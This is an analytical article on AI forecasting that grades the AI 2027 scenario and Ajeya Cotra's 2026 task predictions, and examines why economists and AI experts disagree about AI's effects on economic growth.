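|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China combines its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it by August |
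| Stock market in 2026 | Up 30% | Not up 30% by December |
| Anti-AI protest of 10,000 people in Washington, 2026 | Yes | None by December |

In February 2026 the group estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within each topic before averaging across topics. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

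The score also depends on an error in the original publication, whose graph of coding time horizons did not match the group's own model. Real horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown on the mistaken graph, but at 104% of the pace in the corrected model. Forecasters grading themselves could reasonably use either comparison, but most readers in April 2025 saw the mistaken graph.

The forecast of how much AI would speed up research scored worst. The group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, so the forecast had a lower starting point. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, a blog that had questioned the grading, a member of the group said that this revision accounted for most of the low score and that the rate of improvement had been less disappointing.

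*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August. Real progress was faster in 2026, but the group had also dropped its oldest predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. Its SWE-Bench Verified prediction was one of its clearest misses, so removing it probably raised the average. The largest remaining error was in how many people would name AI as a major public concern.

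Outside graders reach similar results. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a check by MIT Technology Review, reports that Johannes Haus, a consultant, split the scenario into 66 testable claims and estimated that real progress until late 2026 ran at about 70% of the scenario's pace. The check found the scenario largely correct on AI companies' revenue, data centre spending, coding and hacking, but much less accurate on markets and public reaction. The scenario underestimated revenue in one case, giving its leading company $35 billion for 2026, a figure Anthropic had almost reached by October.

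The group's later forecasts are a harder test of its judgment than the scenario because they include probabilities. In August, even its most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's settings, implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. But Lifland and colleagues derived a factor of 1.7 from METR's assessment of Anthropic. If that estimate is correct, the forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, nearly as bad as the superforecasters' score on the Mathematical Olympiad, and some of the best-known optimists about AI also underestimated it.

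Kokotajlo has also changed his dates often. In January 2026 his median for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November he thought AI would probably pass an even harder test, replacing all human AI researchers, during 2027. Revising a forecast on new evidence is good practice, and the group dates each version. But a forecaster who has published four dates will usually have one that looks accurate afterwards, so a fair assessment has to score each one for as long as it stood.

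Grades based on old figures can also mislead. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sketched how AI revenue would reach an annual rate of roughly $100 billion. In mid-2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found revenue well behind this, citing spring figures of about $25 billion for OpenAI and up to $20 billion for Anthropic. By July the two companies had reached $100 billion combined, but neither had reached it alone, so whether he was right still depends on whether he meant one company or several. His forecast that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027 remains open.

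### Cotra's ten tasks

The most useful individual record is probably Ajeya Cotra's, because she gave probabilities for specific tasks early in the year. On 14 January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. She graded these forecasts in August (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

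| Area | Easier task (80%) | August | Harder task (20%) | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film of festival quality, over ten minutes long | Not done |
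| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |

Cotra concluded that AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and roughly on track in logistics and video. Overall, she thought AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. The number of completed tasks alone is weaker evidence for this estimate. Her probabilities imply five completed tasks by 31 December, or three by 13 August if they arrive evenly. AI had completed three by then, or four with the mathematics paper, which is at most a third more than expected. Her estimate also depends on how comfortably AI passed some of the tests, such as the Olympiad, where several systems got a perfect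 score.

Cotra also had to make new judgments to grade some of her predictions. Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, and Cotra argued that the fairest way to compare it with a child was by the computation each used, a standard her January prediction had not mentioned. For Slay the Spire, the January target was a win rate like a top player's, while the August post describes a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is an easier target. The grade is the same under either version, because agents won none of 21 games at a moderately raised difficulty.

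Cotra had two AI models, Fable and Sol, do much of the checking. Fable at first counted the four-minute video as done, but when Cotra asked for examples, the best were simple scenes such as fish swimming. She also sided with Sol against Fable on the birthday party. Using AI to grade forecasts removes the bias from the forecaster's wish to have been right, but may add another if models accept claims about AI too readily.

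Later evidence mostly supports her view that her forecasts were too low. An AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in October, which leaves little doubt that AI can do the mathematics, although agents may still struggle to write a good paper about it. She had predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, but within weeks she thought this "much too conservative". In November, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. She predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had almost reached that by July. Her forecast of 169 for the best score on Epoch AI's index looks more accurate, since GPT-6 Astra had reached 166.

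Her errors had gone the other way a year earlier. For 2025 she overestimated results on almost every benchmark and predicted $17 billion in revenue, just over half the actual figure. Lowering all her 2026 benchmark forecasts to correct for those overestimates would have made the time horizon forecast worse.

The two logistics tasks test whether AI can do everyday work that nobody has turned into a benchmark. For the birthday party, an agent has to find a date, send invitations, track replies, and order enough food and a cake that fits the theme, all within budget. Current models seem able to do each part, but Cotra could find no clear case of an agent doing the whole job. She suspects it might work if someone built the scaffold more carefully and spent more on computation than a child's party is worth. If so, people are not yet using an ability that current models already have, and a cheap,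 well-designed product could change that without a better model.

The wedding is different because people already pay planners thousands of dollars, so a company that could automate the work would have a strong reason to advertise it. Cotra thinks agents still lack the reliability and judgment to negotiate with caterers and photographers over several months. The number of steps alone makes a wedding much harder to plan than a party. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time would plan a 40-step party without a mistake 82% of the time, but a 300-step wedding only 22% of the time.

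## Why do informed people disagree?

Forecasters with good track records still disagree widely about the next few years, often after reading the same evidence. They may disagree about how capable AI will be in 2030, or expect similar capabilities but disagree about the economic effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to find out which kind of disagreement is larger.

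Researchers asked 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public to forecast the US economy. Respondents made forecasts first with no set assumption about AI, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed it, and two of the economists came from the researchers' list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names.

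### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The last five rows of the table give the economists' average probabilities and median forecasts.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can do half of one-day jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
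| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable with normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Unload a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, anywhere in the world |
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
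| Adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Without assuming anything about AI, the median economist forecast economic growth of 2.5% a year in both periods, barely above the recent 2.4%. Even AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks would add only about one percentage point to annual growth. The share of adults working or seeking work would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest to ageing and other trends.

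In their written explanations, economists most often said that slow and uneven adoption would hold growth back, giving electrification, cars and personal computers as examples. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute summary of the study, reports that the respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to make major scientific breakthroughs.

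AI experts (the company staff and policy researchers together) gave rapid progress a 16.1% chance, hardly more than the economists did. But they expected it to bring growth of 5.3% a year by the late 2040s, while the economists expected 3.5%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 12.6% chance and expected it to bring 4.0% growth.

The probabilities may already be out of date. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, yet in October 2026 an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. AI hasn't made similar progress in robotics or novel writing, so a panel judging the scenarios today could still disagree about which fits best.

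### Separating the two kinds of disagreement

Suppose four people all expect growth of 2.5% a year without rapid AI progress. Each person's overall forecast is

p × g + (1 − p) × 2.5%

where p is the chance they give rapid progress and g is the growth they expect if it happens.

| Person | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if it happens | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 4% | 3.1% |
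| Ben | 10% | 4% | 2.65% |
| Carla | 25% | 8% | 3.875% |
| David | 25% | 3% | 2.625% |

Anna and Ben disagree only about AI, and their forecasts are 0.45 points apart. Carla and David agree about AI but disagree about the economy, and their forecasts are 1.25 points apart. If someone showed Ben and David proof that rapid progress was coming, Ben would raise his forecast to 4%, while David would raise his to only 3%.

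Real forecasters are also unsure of their own answers, so Karger and colleagues asked for ranges as well as medians and fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers. They then pooled the distributions and split the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into parts. One part comes from each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen and what would follow. The other parts come from differences between people, like Carla and David's or Anna and Ben's.

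| Economists' forecasts | Own uncertainty | Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | Disagreement about AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, 2050 | 80.8% | 19.0% | 0.1% |

Most of the variance in forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty. The typical economist's 80% range for growth in the late 2040s under rapid AI progress runs from 1% to 7%. The remaining variance is disagreement between people. For growth in 2030, differences over what growth would be at a given level of AI progress account for about fifty times as much of that disagreement as differences over AI progress itself.

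A second survey had similar results. In February 2026, LEAP asked its own panel a shorter version of the questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the original sample, but both groups forecast 2.5% growth for 2030. Assuming rapid progress, LEAP's median computer scientist forecast 5% growth by 2030 and its median economist forecast 3%.

### Why fifty to one is too high

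The economists' own quartiles allow a simpler check, using two comparisons. In the first, one economist gives slow progress a 60% chance and rapid progress 6.7%, while another gives them 16.8% and 20%. These values mark off the most pessimistic and most optimistic quarters of economists. Both expect the median growth in each scenario, so only their views on AI differ. In the second, both give each scenario its average probability, but one expects lower-quartile growth in each scenario and the other expects upper-quartile growth.

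| What differs | Pessimist's forecast for 2030 | Optimist's forecast for 2030 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the probabilities of the scenarios | 2.29% | 2.64% | 0.35 points |
| Only the growth expected in each scenario | 2.03% | 2.90% | 0.87 points |

Disagreement about growth within the scenarios still matters more, but the ratio is two and a half to one. The official ratio is much higher partly because variance squares every difference. The decomposition also treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, because the survey asked for ranges only with rapid progress or with no assumption about progress. Someone who expects slow progress and someone who expects moderate progress therefore count as agreeing about AI, and any resulting difference in their growth forecasts counts as disagreement about the economy.

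Not all of the economic disagreement is about AI, either. Even when economists assume slow AI progress, the lower and upper quartiles of their growth forecasts are 1.5% and 2.2%. Some of that gap must come from different views on immigration, ageing or trade. In the first row of the decomposition, 10.5 of the 16.1 percentage points come from the combined slow and moderate scenario and only 5.6 from the rapid one. Karger and colleagues' conclusion that economists disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI is more specific than these figures support.

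The results for 2050 have another problem, because the scenarios end in 2030. Two economists could agree that AI progress will be slow until 2030, while one expects superintelligence in 2035 and the other doesn't expect it at all. Their forecasts for 2050 would differ because of AI, but the method would again count this as a disagreement about the economy.

Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people who assume "rapid" progress may have different machines in mind, because each scenario combines mental work with robotics. They doubt this matters much, since respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. The survey may also have made people's views on AI look more alike than they were. Before giving their own probabilities, respondents saw the average answers of an earlier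 expert panel, including 22.3% for rapid progress, and some may have stayed close to those figures.

### Cunningham's case that the dispute is about AI

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham compared 14 published forecasts instead of surveying people. He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues quote and dispute this conclusion.

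The published forecasts differ widely in what they assume AI can do. The economist Daron Acemoglu assumes that 20% of American work tasks are exposed to AI and that firms can profitably automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, within ten years. He calculates that AI would then add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that machines can do everything within 20 years, and in their model growth rises to about 18% a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also begins its explanation of the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek with the kinds of work AI can do.

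Acemoglu's 23% is partly an economic judgment about which tasks are worth automating. But even if firms could profitably automate every exposed task, his estimate would rise only about fourfold, to 0.3 points a year. Most of the gap between his estimate and 18% comes from assuming a different kind of AI.

Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, come close to directly testing how much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about AI. They keep the same economic model and vary those assumptions. With modest progress, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and growth reaches 15% a year. Different assumptions about AI can therefore produce nearly the whole range of published growth forecasts on their own.

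But if AI does half of all cognitive work, firms have already adopted it. The survey's rapid scenario describes AI that could do at least that much, whether or not firms use it, and the median economist still forecast growth of 3.3%. Much of the gap between 3.3% and 15% therefore comes from different assumptions about how quickly firms would adopt such AI. Slow adoption was the economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth.

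The two findings can be reconciled because the odds of rapid progress matter more to people who expect more growth from it. If Anna and Ben both expected growth of 15% with rapid progress, their overall forecasts would be 7.5% and 3.75%, almost four points apart instead of 0.45, and they would naturally argue about AI. An economist who thinks rapid progress would add one point has little reason to care whether its probability is 10% or 40%. In a hypothetical example from Karger and colleagues, rapid progress raises growth to between 6% and 8%, and the difference between scenarios accounts for 89% of the variance. Cunningham's explanation therefore fits the extremes of the published debate, while the explanation from Karger and colleagues fits their fairly moderate sample of economists, which they accept may have missed the people with the most extreme views on AI.

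A result about growth also does little to explain disagreements over dates. The twenty-year gap between Kokotajlo's forecast and the median LEAP expert's is a disagreement about capabilities, regardless of how either thinks GDP would respond.

### One trend, several dates

Forecasters can reach different dates from the same measurement. In May 2026, METR's record 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes four times out of five, was 3.1 hours. Suppose someone wants to know when it will reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The number of doublings needed is

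log₂(160 / 3.1) ≈ 5.7

If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches that level in about 23 months (spring 2028). If it doubles every seven months, which is close to METR's long-run estimate, it takes about 40 months (autumn 2029). The next table adds two other choices a forecaster might make.

| Target at 80% success | Doublings | Every four months | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
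| 160 hours (a working month) | 5.7 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 9.3 | Summer 2029 | Autumn 2031 |
| 160 hours of everyday office work, if AI's horizon there is 33 times shorter | 10.7 | End of 2029 | Summer 2032 |

The factor of 33 in the last row is Naam's rough estimate of the gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal work, and the calculation assumes that both improve at the same speed. The answers span more than four years depending on these choices, although nobody disputes the starting point.

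New measurements can narrow the range. By 20 November, the horizon should have reached about nine hours at the faster rate and six at the slower one. Converting the 50% horizons in METR's November results gives roughly 7 to 10 hours. If that conversion is right, the results fit the faster rate better.

Even the latest date in the table is well before 2040. So people who forecast 2040 or 2050 must expect the trend to slow a great deal, or think that AI with a long time horizon would still be unable to do much of the work humans do.

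### Do benchmarks measure what matters?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, disagree on this point. Lifland's group built its forecasts largely on benchmarks. As *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains, the group wanted to know when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extends METR's trend. The other estimates when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems, and then adds time to close the gaps between the benchmark and the job.

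Erdil gives more weight to abilities that benchmarks barely test, such as acting independently over long periods, and thinks they may be much harder to achieve. He also led the work on GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI that, with its standard settings, projects growth of 30% a year by 2035. But Cunningham quotes him as saying that he doesn't predict such growth over the next ten years, partly because the model may be wrong.

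Recent evidence partly supports each side. AI agents' rapid gains on freelance projects suggest that progress on tests carries over to some paid work. But when Epoch AI tried two models with nearly equal benchmark scores on its own work, their performance differed widely.

### How much do definitions explain?

Some disagreements disappear once people define their terms, as with Huang's loose use of "AGI" and LEAP's strict one.

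Growth forecasts have a similar but smaller problem. Some economists forecast labour productivity, the output from an hour of work, while others forecast total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital together. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American total factor productivity growth, which it converts to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity. Readers who saw the two ranges separately could mistake them for rival forecasts. According to Cunningham, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply total factor productivity growth by about 1.5 to convert it to labour productivity growth. That conversion would raise Acemoglu's forecast from 0.07 points to only about 0.1, so it explains almost none of his disagreement with Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, whose economists expect about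 1.5 points.

Estimates can also differ because economists use incompatible models. In a working paper in the economics publication ProMarket, Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron attribute much of the spread to separate, unreconciled models of growth, jobs and prices. They also think forecasters focus too much on what AI can do now and too little on how fast it spreads and how much of each job it could eventually take over. Their combined model gives about $2 trillion in additional long-run output and the loss of about 20 million American jobs. That is twice the job loss implied by the economists' forecasts for rapid progress, so combining the models does not by itself produce agreement.

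### Which past technology is AI like?

Aghion and Bunel show how much a forecast can depend on the choice of historical comparison. If AI raises productivity as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, they calculate that it will add 1.3 percentage points a year to growth. If it resembles the American computer and internet boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, it will add 0.8. After ten years, productivity would be about 14% higher in the first case and 8% higher in the second.

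They also tried Acemoglu's method, which multiplies the share of tasks AI affects by the savings on each. Using their own reading of the research on each step, they got a median of 0.68 points a year, almost ten times his figure. Their estimates therefore depended less on which of two historical booms they chose than on how they judged the evidence on current AI.

History is an even less certain guide to timing. Goldman Sachs assumes that productivity booms begin about 20 years after a breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses have adopted the technology. That would put the start of the AI boom around 2037 if the breakthrough was the transformer in 2017, or around 2042 if it was ChatGPT in late 2022. Yet a quarter of American firms already use AI, so adoption could reach half well before either date.

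People who expect explosive growth reject such comparisons because AI might take over both production and research. Economists who model that possibility find that growth could keep accelerating, because additional output funds more machines, which produce more ideas. Several economists in the survey answered that no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10%. That record is a good reason to give such growth a low probability, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of machines that can replace researchers, because no economy has had them.

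Karger and colleagues displayed graphs of historical data prominently next to their survey questions, and they suggest this may have kept respondents' growth forecasts too close to old trends. They could test this by hiding the graphs from a random half of the respondents next time.

### Unreleased models and private incentives

People inside AI companies see new models months before everyone else, which could give them good reason to be more optimistic. Readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic likewise know less than METR does.

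However, private information can't explain the most extreme forecasts. Christiano and Kokotajlo expect faster progress than most company heads do, and neither runs a company with unreleased models. Patel moved his dates forward by years, largely because of published results. Seeing models a few months early would also explain a disagreement about next spring much better than one about 2050.

Money and careers could bias forecasts too, since Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic all gain when customers and investors expect a lot from AI. But Amodei argues for legal limits on the speed of AI development, which could cost Anthropic a great deal, though they might also hold back its rivals. Sceptics have their own interests, because an academic who has argued for years that language models are a dead end would lose some standing by admitting a mistake.

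Track records don't distinguish between these explanations. Company leaders might have come closer than most groups in Todd's comparison because they had seen the next model, or because people who always promise rapid progress look accurate when progress is rapid. Their habit of promising things too early could reflect a sales motive or ordinary overconfidence.

The best available evidence comes from the survey, whose respondents were not addressing investors. If inside knowledge or financial interest strongly affected beliefs about AI progress, company staff should have given rapid progress much higher odds than economists did. The AI experts as a group gave it only two percentage points more. This is weak evidence that executives' public optimism is not typical of people who work on AI. The AI experts included almost as many policy researchers as company staff, and many of the staff may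 never have used an unreleased frontier model. Respondents also had little financial reason to be accurate, because Karger and colleagues paid the experts by the hour and gave prizes for the best explanations, not the best forecasts.
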